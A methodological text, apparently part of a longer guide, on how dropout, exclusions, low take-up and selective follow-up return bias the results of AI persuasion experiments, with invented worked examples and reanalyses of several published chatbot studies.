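This method may reveal little about the people who left, as a health trial shows. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited US adults aged 45 to 75 who said they had never been screened for bowel cancer or were unsure whether they had. One arm talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which people explore their own reasons for change. The other arms read a single message from GPT-4.1, a patient leaflet by medical experts, or a short story about a cat and a dog. Everyone spent at least three minutes on the task. Before and after it, they rated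 how likely they were to take a stool test and to have a colonoscopy within a year.

Of the 984 people who entered the study, 45 never gave the closing ratings. Dropout differed between arms (p = 0.041) and was higher in the single-message arm than in the chatbot arm. The main analysis excluded the people who dropped out, and a second analysis used their first ratings in place of the missing ones. The table shows the effect on intention to take a stool test, relative to the story. The last column is the effect among finishers multiplied by the share of that arm who finished.

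| Arm | Missing | Effect, finishers only | Effect, baseline carried forward | Finishers' effect × share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.6% | 13.75 | 12.90 | 12.98 |
| Single AI message | 7.3% | 12.87 | 11.87 | 11.93 |
| Expert leaflet | 4.1% | 7.54 | 7.09 | 7.23 |
| Story (control) | 2.0% | – | – | – |

Sehgal and colleagues took the similarity of the two analyses as a sign that unequal dropout was unlikely to explain their results. However, ratings in the control arm barely changed, so counting the missing participants as unchanged was bound to shrink each effect by roughly the share missing, which is why the last two columns nearly match. The check would have given much the same result even if the people who dropped out had been angry with the chatbot.

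Worst-case bounds give better support for the main finding. The missing shares in the chatbot and story groups add up to 7.6%, so the range between the bounds is 7.6 points wide. Missing answers alone therefore could not produce a 13-point effect. The chatbot's 6.2-point lead over the expert leaflet is less secure, because the range for that comparison is 9.7 points wide.

The trial had also lost people earlier. The researchers randomised 1,299 eligible people before inviting them to the main survey, and 315 never entered it, so they had no first rating to carry forward. Their absence does not bias the comparison if the invitations were identical in every arm.

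### Two corrections applied to the same experiments

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, carried baseline values forward to fill in missing outcomes and also calculated Lee bounds. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another about a week after the assassination of the US activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

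Participants described their view of the event in their own words. An AI model summarised it, and they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the summary was true. The software then assigned half of them to a conversation of at least five rounds in which Google's Gemini tried to talk them out of conspiracy theories about the event. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about it, and a quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. The analysis covers the 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second whose answers before assignment suggested at least some belief in a conspiracy.

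In the first experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking arm, 3 out of the pet debate arm and none out of the fact-list arm. These counts include people who did not believe a conspiracy theory. Among believers, the losses were 24 of 235 (10.2%), 3 of 131 (2.3%) and 0 of 96. In the second experiment, the same three arms lost 28, 12 and 3 people, respectively. Among believers, the losses were 2.8% in the debunking arm, 3.5% in the pet debate arm and 0.4% in the fact-list arm.

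For the main results, the researchers set each dropout's second rating equal to their first rating. The debunking conversation lowered people's confidence in their own theory by 6.95 points in the first experiment and 7.48 in the second, compared with the pet debate. Compared with the fact list, the reductions were 5.60 and 6.48 points.

The imputation made the effect in the first experiment smaller. Among people who finished, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.45 points compared with the other two arms combined. When dropouts were included and assumed not to have changed their beliefs, the reductions compared with each arm separately were both smaller than that.

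Across the two experiments, 12 comparisons were statistically significant. They covered participants' own theories, belief in a cover-up, belief in hidden factors and, in the second experiment only, trust in the official explanation. Costello and colleagues calculated Lee bounds for all 12, and a wider 95% interval that allows for chance. The table lists the five significant comparisons from the first experiment and the two for participants' own theories from the second. Negative numbers mean less belief after the debunking conversation.

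| Experiment and belief | Compared with | Raw difference | Lee bounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, own theory | Pet debate | −9.13 | −12.01 to −7.49 | −16.61 to −2.84 |
| Trump, cover-up | Pet debate | −10.27 | −14.57 to −7.28 | −20.58 to −1.16 |
| Trump, hidden factors | Pet debate | −8.86 | −13.31 to −6.34 | −19.65 to −0.03 |
| Trump, own theory | Fact list | −4.58 | −8.96 to −1.80 | −13.90 to 3.50 |
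| Trump, hidden factors | Fact list | −7.99 | −13.35 to −4.44 | −19.63 to 2.27 |
| Kirk, own theory | Pet debate | −7.95 | −8.18 to −7.40 | −11.65 to −3.77 |
| Kirk, own theory | Fact list | −6.15 | −7.55 to −5.58 | −10.92 to −2.25 |

The Lee bounds exclude zero in all 12 comparisons. Their 95% intervals also exclude zero in all seven comparisons from the second experiment. In the first experiment, the intervals exclude zero for the comparisons with the pet debate, though only just for hidden factors. They include zero for both comparisons with the fact list. The debunking conversation therefore very probably had a larger effect than the pet debate. The first experiment provides weaker evidence that it also had a larger effect than the fact list, partly because only 96 believers read the list.

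The bounds are much tighter in the second experiment because of dropout rates. To compare participants' own theories with the pet debate, the researchers trimmed 8.1% of the control ratings (about ten people's ratings) in the first experiment and 0.7% of the debunking ratings in the second.

The published reduction of 6.95 points is just below its Lee bounds of 7.49 to 12.01, which is possible because the two were calculated differently and cover different people. The researchers adjusted the 6.95 for first ratings and counted dropouts as having no change in their ratings. They calculated the bounds from raw averages, and the bounds apply only to always-responders, the participants who would respond whichever condition they were assigned to.

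A rough calculation from the published figures gives worst-case bounds for the same comparison, without assuming anything about who left. Average belief at the end was about 81 in the pet debate and about 9 points lower in the debunking arm. In the case least favourable to the AI, where everyone who left the debunking arm would have finished fully convinced, at 100, and everyone who left the pet debate would have finished at 0, the reduction would still be about 4 points. At the other extreme, it would be about 17. The unfavourable case lowers the estimate only to a limited extent because most people already held their theory firmly, so the missing debunking ratings could not have been much higher than the observed ones. Allowing for chance variation, the lower figure could be about zero.

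In the second experiment, Gemini wrongly told participants in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these participants in the analysis. Seven of them were believers, all in the debunking arm, so excluding them would have created further missing data on only one side of the comparison.

### Inverse probability weighting

If resistant people are more likely to quit, the resistant people who remain can stand in for those who left. In inverse probability weighting, the analyst estimates each person's probability of staying from what she knew about them beforehand, such as their first rating, age, education and trust in AI. She does this separately in each arm, usually with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Each person who stayed then counts 1/p times, where p is their estimated probability of staying. The average for an arm becomes

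sum of (Y / p) divided by sum of (1 / p)

where both sums run over the people who gave a second rating, Y.

In the example, all 500 people in the AI arm who started at 60 stayed, so each counts once. Of the 500 who started at 40, 400 stayed, so their probability of staying is 0.8 and each counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighted average of the AI arm is then 58, and the effect is 8.0 points, which is the correct figure for everyone randomised.

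Weighting requires assuming that, among people in the same arm with the same measured characteristics, those who left would have given the same answers on average as those who stayed. If all 2,000 people had started at 50, everyone who stayed in the AI arm would have received the same weight, and the estimate would have remained at 8.9. Lo and colleagues recommend looking for characteristics that predict dropout, but point out that researchers can only assume, from their knowledge of the subject, that they have measured enough of them.

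The weights also fail if some kind of person always leaves the study, because nobody remains to represent them. If they almost always leave, the few who stay get very large weights. Someone with a 2% chance of staying counts as 50 people, so one unusual answer can change the estimate.

Short experiments with few dropouts give the analyst little information for adjusting for attrition. In the Trump experiment, people who dropped out reported slightly higher trust in AI than those who finished (p = 0.049), but the two groups did not differ reliably in demographics or initial beliefs. Weighting on those characteristics would probably have changed the estimated effect little, which is reassuring only if they capture why people left. Costello and colleagues used weighting only for their later surveys, where far more people were missing.

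The next table changes who leaves the worked example, or how the leavers would have answered. The weights use only the first rating.

| Who leaves | True effect, everyone | Worst-case bounds | Lee bounds | Baseline carried forward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 resistant people leave the AI arm | 8.0 | 4.0 to 14.0 | 8.9 to 11.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| The same people leave, but would have dropped from 40 to 30 | 7.0 | 4.0 to 14.0 | 8.9 to 11.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
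| 100 open people leave the AI arm | 8.0 | 0.4 to 10.4 | 4.9 to 7.1 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 100 resistant people leave the AI arm and 100 open people leave the control arm | 8.0 | 0.0 to 20.0 | 11.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The top two rows differ only in what the missing answers would have been, so an analyst would see the same data in both. Carrying the baseline forward and weighting both give 8.0 in each row, so their agreement does not show that 8.0 is right.

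Lo and colleagues suggest using weighting and bounds together, since weighting depends on a model of who stays, which worst-case bounds don't need. They also describe double sampling, in which researchers contact a random subset of the people who left and try to get an answer, usually by offering more money. Even a modest number of replies can help because they come from people who left. If researchers reached a random 50 of the 100 people who quit the AI arm and all 50 answered, their average would estimate the missing L₁ directly. In practice, some would refuse again, and researchers would still need bounds for them. In a persuasion study, a rating collected days later may also no longer reflect what the person thought when they closed the chat window.

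## Analysing everyone assigned, or only those who took part

Bounds and weights deal with missing answers. Researchers face a different problem when participants give answers but don't do what the study asked. Some never open the chat, some type two words and leave it, and some fail a question meant to catch people who aren't reading. Researchers must decide whether to include these participants' ratings in the analysis.

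An *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps everyone in the arm they were assigned to, including people assigned a conversation who never had one. A *per-protocol* analysis compares only participants who took the treatment as planned, to estimate what the conversation itself does. This can bias the comparison because people choose whether to take part. The treatment arm is reduced to those who accepted the conversation, while the control arm still mixes people who would have accepted it with people who would have refused.

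### The effect of an offer and the effect of a conversation

In this invented example, researchers offer a chat about a policy to 1,000 people and offer nothing to another 1,000. The 40% who accept the chat start at 60 on the 0 to 100 scale and rise to 70. The other 60% refuse and stay at 50. The control arm contains the same mixture of people, but nobody can tell which of them would have accepted.

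| Mean second rating | Would accept (40%) | Would refuse (60%) | Whole arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a chat | 70 | 50 | 58 |
| Not offered | 60 | 50 | 54 |

The intention-to-treat effect is 58 − 54, or 4 points. A per-protocol analysis that compares the 400 people who chatted with the whole control arm gives 70 − 54, or 16 points. The chat caused ten of those points. The other six were there before the chat, because the people who wanted to chat already liked the policy more. Subtracting first ratings would remove the six points here, but many outcomes, such as whether a doctor prescribes a drug, have no first rating.

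The *complier average causal effect* is the effect among people who take the treatment when offered it and not otherwise. Researchers can estimate it without knowing which control participants are compliers. The refusers in the offered arm average 50. If the offer had no effect on them, the control participants who would have refused also average 50, because the offer was randomly assigned. They make up 60% of the control arm, which averages 54, so the other 40% must average (54 − 0.6 × 50) / 0.4, or 60. The people who accepted averaged 70, so the chat moved them by 10 points.

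The usual formula gets there in one step:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (take-up in the offered arm − take-up in the control arm)

In the example this is 4 / (0.4 − 0), or 10 points. The division also increases the margin of error. If the intention-to-treat estimate is 4 points give or take 2, the complier estimate is 10 give or take 5, so the evidence for the larger estimate is no stronger.

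The formula depends above all on the assumption that an unused offer has no effect, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. Suppose the invitation describes the policy attractively, and reading it moves refusers up by 1 point. The offered arm then averages 58.6, the intention-to-treat effect is 4.6, and the formula puts the effect of the chat at 11.5 points when it is still only 10. The error is the effect on refusers multiplied by the ratio of refusers to accepters, so it grows quickly as take-up falls.

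The same assumption can fail when researchers count only completed conversations as take-up. Suppose 50% of an arm finish the chat and move by 10 points, 30% quit halfway and move by 4, and the rest never start. The intention-to-treat effect is 6.2 points. Dividing by the 50% who finished gives 12.4, which is too high because it attributes the quitters' movement to the finishers. Dividing by the 80% who started gives 7.75, the correct average for that group.

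The remaining assumptions are easier to satisfy. Besides the usual conditions for a randomised comparison, the offer must not deter anyone who would otherwise have used the chatbot. This condition is always met if the control arm has no access to the chatbot.

### A hospital chatbot that most patients ignored

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which take-up was far below 40%. For a month in the summer of 2025, a public hospital in Sichuan, China, sent a chatbot link to a random half of the patients who booked appointments online with certain doctors. Patients could describe their symptoms to the chatbot before the visit. Nobody had instructed it to persuade them, but its advice was more favourable to tests than to medicines. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. It attached a caution to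 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, and to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics and of traditional Chinese medicine.

Patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of visits in the treatment arm (998 of 5,828). The table shows effects in percentage points. The estimate for return visits is marginally significant.

| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Effect among users |
|---|---|---|
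| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16.1 |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 | −7.0 |

The effects among users are roughly the effects of the offer divided by 0.171. Chen, Li and colleagues did not simply compare users with non-users. In their data, users were younger and more likely to be male, employed and visiting for the first time. First visits at this hospital led to fewer prescriptions and more tests anyway, so part of that difference could have been wrongly attributed to the chatbot in a direct comparison.

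The 27-point figure is less reliable than the 4.6-point one because it assumes that the offer affected prescribing only among patients who used the tool. The hospital also sent patients a message urging them to use it, which may have led some who ignored the link to look up their symptoms or ask another AI. With take-up at 17.1%, each percentage point by which the offer reduced prescribing among non-users would add about 4.8 points to the estimated effect among users.

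The experiment is better protected against one patient's chatbot affecting another patient's treatment. Doctors who saw many patients carrying AI advice might have changed how they treated everybody, so the researchers assigned 62 of the 179 doctors to see no patients with chatbot access. Patients without the chatbot fared about the same whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had it.

An intention-to-treat analysis needs outcomes for people who ignored the treatment, and the hospital's records supplied them for everyone who turned up. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, at similar rates in each group. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the published counts imply response rates of about 11.0% in the treatment arm and 13.5% among control patients of the same doctors. Respondents offered the chatbot were less likely to say they would fully follow the doctor's advice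 (84.5% against about 90%). Because so few patients answered, worst-case bounds on that difference would be about 175 percentage points wide, out of a possible 200.

A hospital deciding whether to send out such a link needs the intention-to-treat effect, because most of its patients would ignore the link too. A researcher who wants to know how strongly the advice sways people who read it needs the complier effect. Neither effect measures how the chatbot would affect the other 83% if they had to use it. Better advertising would bring in some people who ignored this offer, and they might respond differently from those who accepted it.

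In most laboratory-style studies of AI persuasion, the intention-to-treat effect and the complier effect are nearly the same, because researchers pay participants to have the conversation and almost all of them do. If 97% of an arm start the chat, an intention-to-treat effect of 9.4 points implies a complier effect of 9.7. These experiments measure how persuasive a conversation is well, but they are a poor guide to the effect a freely available chatbot would have.

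### How exclusions undo the coin toss

Researchers often remove participants for something that happened during or after the treatment, such as taking too few turns or failing an attention check at the end. The study of spoken conversations discarded people whose transcripts were missing or incoherent. Removing people for something the treatment may have affected is called *post-treatment exclusion*, and it can bias a comparison in the same way as dropout.

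The population from the earlier dropout example shows how. Each arm has 500 open people, whom the AI moves from 60 to 76, and 500 resistant people, who stay at 40. The true effect is 8 points and every participant gives a second rating. The researchers then drop everyone who took fewer than four turns. In the AI arm, 200 resistant people and 50 open people had typed a couple of curt replies. In the control arm, where the chat was about cats, 50 of each kind had. The remaining members of the AI arm average

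(450 × 76 + 300 × 40) / 750 = 61.6

while the control arm still averages 50. The estimate is now 11.6 points. The researchers applied the same rule to both arms, but it caught different people because they were responding to different conversations.

The error can also go the other way. Someone who finds the chatbot convincing may agree after two messages and have nothing more to say. If the rule removed 100 such people from the AI arm and nobody else, the estimate would be 6.0 points.

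Attention checks given after the treatment can bias the comparison if ten minutes of argument tires people more than a short video does, because those who pass in the AI arm will be more attentive than those who pass in the control arm. A rule that excludes people with missing transcripts may apply only to the AI arm, since control participants who watched a video have no transcript. Excluding people for incoherent chat messages can also cause bias, because a hostile participant may type nonsense to a persuader but answer sensibly in a control chat about pets. Researchers can reverse the bias from these exclusions, unlike the bias from dropout, by putting the excluded people back into the analysis.

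Montgomery and colleagues (2018) and Aronow and colleagues (2019) warned about selecting participants based on what they do after treatment. Nakamura and Imai (2026) build on these warnings in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*. They add that the checks themselves are inaccurate, because some inattentive people pass by luck and some attentive people fail because they misread the instruction.

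One of their examples is a 2011 experiment on whether a university should allow a Ku Klux Klan rally. Respondents read an article that stressed either free speech or public safety. They took four attention checks, one before the experiment and three after it. The table shows by how many percentage points the public safety article reduced support for allowing the rally, depending on which respondents the analysis includes.

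| Group | Reduction in support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 376 respondents | 35.9 | 26.7 to 45.1 |
| Passed the check before the experiment | 41.1 | 29.6 to 52.5 |
| Passed all four checks | 39.7 | 27.0 to 52.4 |
| Attentive respondents, corrected for errors in the checks | 47.9 | 34.2 to 61.6 |

The second row is a fair comparison between arms, because the article could not have affected an earlier check. The third may not be, although in this case the two results barely differ. The last row resembles a complier effect. Nakamura and Imai divide the effect in the whole sample by the estimated share of people who were paying attention, which was about three quarters, judging from the figures. They estimate that share from three checks, using the correlations between the results to work out how accurate each check is. This assumes that only attention and measured traits such as age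 link a person's results on the checks. The method also assumes that inattentive people were unaffected on average. The sample is small and the intervals overlap widely, so the exact size of the correction is uncertain.

Comprehension checks are harder to handle, because a participant who fails one may still have absorbed part of the treatment. In another experiment that Nakamura and Imai reanalysed, one arm read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% passed each question, but only 66% passed all three. Dropping the other 34% would leave a selected group to compare with control participants, who had read no tips. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share who passed all three treats the rest as if they had refused the tips and were unaffected by them. But someone who missed a question about web addresses may still have learned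 to check a story's sources. The division therefore overstates the effect, and the corrected estimates fell between its result and the intention-to-treat effect.

### Removing bots, and screening before assignment

There are good reasons for some exclusions. A bot that fills in surveys for money has no opinion to change, so keeping its answers makes the AI look less persuasive to people than it is. In the same population, suppose the true effect among humans is 8 points. If bots that always answer 80 replace 100 of the 1,000 participants in each arm, the AI arm averages 60.2 and the control arm 53.0, so the estimated effect is 7.2 points. Removing the bots from both arms brings the estimate back to 8 points.

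That works only if the researchers can spot bots equally well in each arm. If they use the persuasive chat to detect bots, and the control arm had no chat, they remove 100 bots only from the treatment arm. The estimate becomes 58.0 − 53.0, or 5.0 points, which is further from the truth than if they had left every bot in.

The safest remedy is to screen people before assignment, or at least to exclude them only for something recorded before the treatment. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of TikTok and American views of China, plans to do this with two questions. One asks people to select the answer "I have a question", and the other tells them to ignore their taste in films and tick romance and science fiction. Because both questions come before the treatment, it cannot affect who fails them.

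Early screening has drawbacks. Nakamura and Imai note that a check can prime respondents and change their later answers. People who read carefully at the start may also stop reading halfway through a long chat, which an early check cannot detect. Preregistering a late exclusion rule stops researchers from choosing whichever rule gives the best result, but it does not make the people who remain in each arm comparable.

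### Exclusions in AI persuasion studies

Excluding people who fail an attention check makes little difference when few fail it. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned Americans to talk with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Among all 2,306 participants, the two versions left candidate preferences 2.88 points apart on a 100-point scale. Excluding the 65 people who had failed an attention check widened the gap to 2.98 points. If the conversations had no effect on those 65 people, who made up 2.8% of the sample, excluding them would raise the average effect by about 2.9%, which is roughly the increase observed. For other outcomes, such as Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting, the estimate fell slightly.

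Exclusions matter more when they are numerous and the result is close to the significance threshold. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI, then interacted with an AI that asked for money or steered them towards a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial (p = 0.045).

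The researchers recruited 313 people and analysed 274, after removing those who failed attention checks or exceeded limits on the interaction. The tutorial may well have influenced who exceeded the limits, since in the hotel task the people who took it spent longer with the AI than the others did (p = 0.039). With a p-value so close to 0.05, putting back even a few of the 39 excluded people could change whether the result is significant.

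An exclusion based on the outcome itself is harder to defend, even when the mathematics seems to demand it. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had participants discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from fixed moral rules (deontology), and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome (utilitarianism). In ten dilemmas a harmful act serves the greater good, and in the other ten it does not. The scoring method works as follows:

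U = share of harmful acts rejected when they do not serve the greater good − share rejected when they do

D = share rejected when they do serve the greater good / (1 − U)

U measures utilitarian inclination and D measures deontological inclination. A person who always gives the utilitarian answer has a U of 1, so D becomes zero divided by zero. Lyu and colleagues removed such people, one from the first study and four from the second. These participants may include those the utilitarian AI influenced most, and if so, removing them understates its effect. Only D is undefined for them, so the researchers could have kept them in the analysis of U.

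The first study analysed 124 of 160 recruits. Besides the person with the undefined score, the researchers removed one who never talked to the assigned AI and 34 who missed at least one of three sessions. They assigned participants to an AI only at the second session, so anyone who left after the first did not affect the comparison between arms. Excluding people who had the conversation but skipped the final session two weeks later could affect it. The analysis of the immediate effect left these people out even though they had answered straight after the conversation.

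The immediate differences between the two AIs were large, with a *d* of 0.90 for deontological inclination and 0.98 for utilitarian inclination, so a few missing people would be unlikely to erase them. The second study added a control arm without any AI. Judging from the published tests, its final groups had 92 people for the deontological AI, 85 for the utilitarian AI and 97 for the control. The researchers had aimed for 100 in each. If each group began with exactly 100, the exclusions removed 8, 15 and 3 people, a larger imbalance than chance usually produces. If each participant was instead randomised independently, groups of these sizes would be unsurprising.

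Researchers can also break random assignment by moving people between arms instead of removing them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser, who argued for an assigned answer that was sometimes false. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. If no human partner appeared within three minutes, the software paired the waiting participant with the AI instead. Of the 141 people the AI advised, 66 had been switched to it this way.

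People agreed with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. But those who failed to find a partner may have differed from those who found one, perhaps because they took part at a quieter hour or finished the opening questions at an unusual speed, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison without the people who had no partner. The AI's advantage remained, but the z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) fell from 7.85 to 5.83. By a rough calculation, the smaller sample alone would have reduced the z-statistic to about 6.6, so the advantage itself may have shrunk a little.

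This check does not fully restore random assignment, because the 75 people originally assigned to the AI include some who would have failed to find a human partner, while the human arm includes only people who found one. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would count the 66 in the human arm even though they talked to an AI, so it would measure the effect of trying to find someone a human adviser. A better design would randomise people only once a human partner is free, so that everyone in either arm could have talked to a person.

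## Losing participants before the follow-up survey

An opinion that shifts during a conversation may shift back within weeks. Researchers check for this by surveying the same people again, but many do not return. In the first of the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, about 1% of participants gave no rating straight after the treatment, and 34% gave none five weeks later. Claims that AI persuasion lasts therefore rest on fewer people than claims about its immediate effect, and those people had already been through the treatment when they decided whether to return.

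| Follow-up | Delay | Participants who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | Five weeks | 3,412 of 5,198 (66%) |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Over a month | 84% |
| Costello and colleagues, Trump experiment | Two months | 270 of 462 believers (58%) |
| Costello and colleagues, Kirk experiment | About a month | 872 of 1,042 believers (84%) |

### How selective return changes the result

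Return for the follow-up survey is selective when the people who come back differ from the rest in how much the treatment changed their views or how long the change lasted. Selective return can make an effect seem to persist or fade.

In the invented population from earlier, each arm has 500 open people, whom the AI moves by 16 points, and 500 resistant people, whom it does not move. A month later, 600 people return from each arm, and the difference between the arms has fallen from 8 points to 5.3. Very different events could produce these two numbers, even though they make it look as if two thirds of the effect lasted.

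| What happened | Immediate effect, returners | Later effect, returners | Later effect, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open people lose half their change; 400 open and 200 resistant people return from each arm | 10.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Nobody's change fades; 200 open and 400 resistant people return from each arm | 5.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Half the open people in the AI arm lose all their change; 200 who kept it return, 100 who lost it, and 60% of everyone else | 8.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

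Researchers can distinguish real decay from a change in who is measured by comparing the immediate and later effects among only the participants who return for the follow-up. When people open to persuasion are more likely to return, the effect in this group falls from 10.7 points to 5.3, so about half of it has faded. The effect is 5.3 points both times when resistant people are more likely to return, so none of it has faded.

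The comparison fails if participants are more likely to return when the change lasted, perhaps because people who still care about the subject are more likely to accept the invitation. In that case, both arms keep 60% of their participants, the returners' first ratings match everyone else's, and the immediate effect among them is the same 8 points. The bias doesn't show in any of these figures, but the study finds that 67% of the effect lasted when the true figure is 50%.

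### Political opinions after a month

Chen and colleagues measured support for immigrants' access to college funding with three questions, each on a five-point scale. The chatbot's effect on the average answer fell from 0.363 scale points to 0.206 after five weeks, so 57% seemed to remain. The effect of a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy fell by almost the same proportion, from 0.349 to 0.196.

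At five weeks, 34.8% of participants were missing for the chatbot that said it was an AI, 34.6% for the one that posed as a human, 36.0% for the video and 32.1% for the placebo. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in five. Participants who returned were about two years older on average than the group that gave immediate ratings, and more of them were white (68% compared with 61%). These differences were similar in every arm, and the arms did not differ significantly on any of 14 characteristics measured beforehand.

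That makes the later comparison between arms fairly credible, but the 57% figure still compares two groups of people, about 5,150 for the immediate effect and 3,412 for the later one. If the fall were entirely due to who returned, the returners' immediate effect would also have been 0.206, and the other third would have needed an average effect of about 0.67 to bring the overall figure up to 0.363. They are unlikely to have been more than three times as persuadable as the returners, so at least some of the decay is probably real.

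How much of the effect lasted is less certain, because Chen and colleagues do not report the immediate effect among participants who returned for the follow-up. If it was 0.30, then 69% of it lasted, and if it was 0.45, only 46% did. Worst-case bounds do not help, because with about a third of each arm missing they are 2.7 points wide on a 1-to-5 scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this mismatch in the first of their large UK experiments. To estimate how long the effect of talking to GPT-4o lasted, they included only people who gave ratings both straight after the conversation and a month later, so a change in who answered cannot explain the decline they found. After a month, 36% of the immediate effect remained in conversations about ten policy positions, and 42% remained in a separate set covering a much wider range of positions.

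The figures still describe only people who came back, so they would be too high if people whose opinions had reverted were less likely to return. Hackenburg and colleagues do not give the one-month return rate in their main text or methods section. They describe carrying the baseline forward only for dropout during the original session, which was 3.5% and 1.7% in the two sets of conversations.

The return rate matters because the remaining effect is small. The ten-position conversations with GPT-4o initially moved opinion by about 9 points, so the 36% that remained is a little over 3 points. Worst-case bounds on an effect of that size would include zero unless each arm lost less than about 3% of its participants. All of the follow-ups in the table above lost far more than that.

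### Conspiracy beliefs after a later event

Costello and colleagues invited participants in their Trump experiment back after police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property, two months after the first attempt on his life. They invited participants in their Kirk experiment back after a man attacked a church in Michigan, two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. The researchers asked both groups about the new events, and asked the Kirk group about other popular conspiracy theories too. The follow-ups therefore tested whether debunking one theory made people more sceptical of others, not how much of the original change remained. Participants had not answered these questions before, so the researchers had no baseline ratings to carry forward for people who did not return.

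Return rates in the Trump experiment were nearly equal, at 58.7% in the debunking arm and 58.1% in the two control arms combined. In the Kirk experiment they were 85.7% and 81.6% (p = 0.095). Costello and colleagues also checked whether participants who returned had responded more strongly to the original conversation than those who did not. The table shows the conversation's immediate effect, in points, on participants' belief in their own theories, among those who gave a second rating.

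| Experiment | Returned | Did not return | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | −9.13 | −4.63 | −7.45 |
| Kirk | −7.54 | −6.40 | −7.21 |

In the Trump experiment, the AI reduced belief about twice as much among participants who returned for the follow-up as among those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.135), but one that large could easily distort an estimate of persistence. Suppose a follow-up had repeated the original question and found that the effect among returning participants had halved, to about 4.6 points. Compared with the initial effect of 7.45 points among all participants, it would look as if 61% of the effect had lasted, rather than half.

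To correct for selective return, the researchers used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to returners who resemble the people who stayed away. They estimated each person's chance of returning from four belief ratings, each taken before and after the conversation, and from age, education, party, belief in God and trust in AI. Because they included the later ratings, the weights can correct for people being more likely to return if the AI had changed their beliefs.

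| Follow-up outcome | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: only a few powerful people will know the truth (odds ratio) | 0.52 (p = 0.009) | 0.55 (p = 0.023) |
| Trump: the truth will be hidden from most people (odds ratio) | 0.48 (p = 0.004) | 0.49 (p = 0.007) |
| Kirk: conspiracy beliefs about the church attack (points) | −0.46 (p = 0.75) | −0.03 (p = 0.98) |
| Kirk: other popular conspiracy theories (points) | −3.33 (p = 0.044) | −2.34 (p = 0.16) |

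An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of holding the belief were half as high in the debunking arm as in the control arms. Weighting barely changed the Trump results, but the effect on other conspiracy theories after the Kirk experiment shrank by one point and was no longer significant.

One reason for the change may be an imbalance in beliefs about a cover-up. Returners in the debunking arm had ended the original session 3.05 points less convinced of a cover-up than non-returners with similar first ratings, while returners in the control arms had ended it 1.95 points more convinced. Both differences make the AI look more persuasive when only returners are compared. However, only this one of eight such tests was significant, so the imbalance could be due to chance.

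The Kirk result was fragile even before weighting. When Costello and colleagues adjusted for a three-question measure of initial belief instead of a single rating, the unweighted effect was −2.92 points (p = 0.053). The experiment had only about a 44% chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points. The weighted 95% interval runs from −5.61 to 0.92, so the follow-up is compatible with either a useful reduction in other conspiracy beliefs or none.

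Weights can correct only for differences that researchers measured. In the invented example, weighting by the first two ratings would recover the later effects of 4 and 8 points if open or resistant people return more often. But the estimate would stay at 5.3 if people who kept their new opinion return more often than people who lost it, because both groups gave the same first two ratings.

None of the 27 believers who quit the original Trump session took the follow-up survey, so the weighted estimates depend on the assumption that other people can represent them.

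### Relating later change to earlier change

By the time of a follow-up, the effect is usually smaller and so is the sample, which makes a difference between arms harder to detect. Lin and colleagues therefore used what they call a persistence analysis in their US election experiment. It fits the equation

later rating − first rating = b₀ + b₁ × (second rating − first rating) + b₂ × first rating

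and interprets b₁ as the share of the immediate change that remains. For candidate preference, b₁ was 0.34 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44), so about a third of the change appeared to last for more than a month.

To allow for selective return, Lin and colleagues then assumed that the 16% of participants who did not return had gone back completely to their first ratings. This lowered the estimate to 0.25. If the non-returners' immediate changes had been like everyone else's, the estimate would have fallen only to about 0.29, so their immediate changes may have been larger.

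The method detects persistence well in simulated data. Across 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and other settings, b₁ was significant in 85% of them, while a comparison of the arms at follow-up was significant in 41%.

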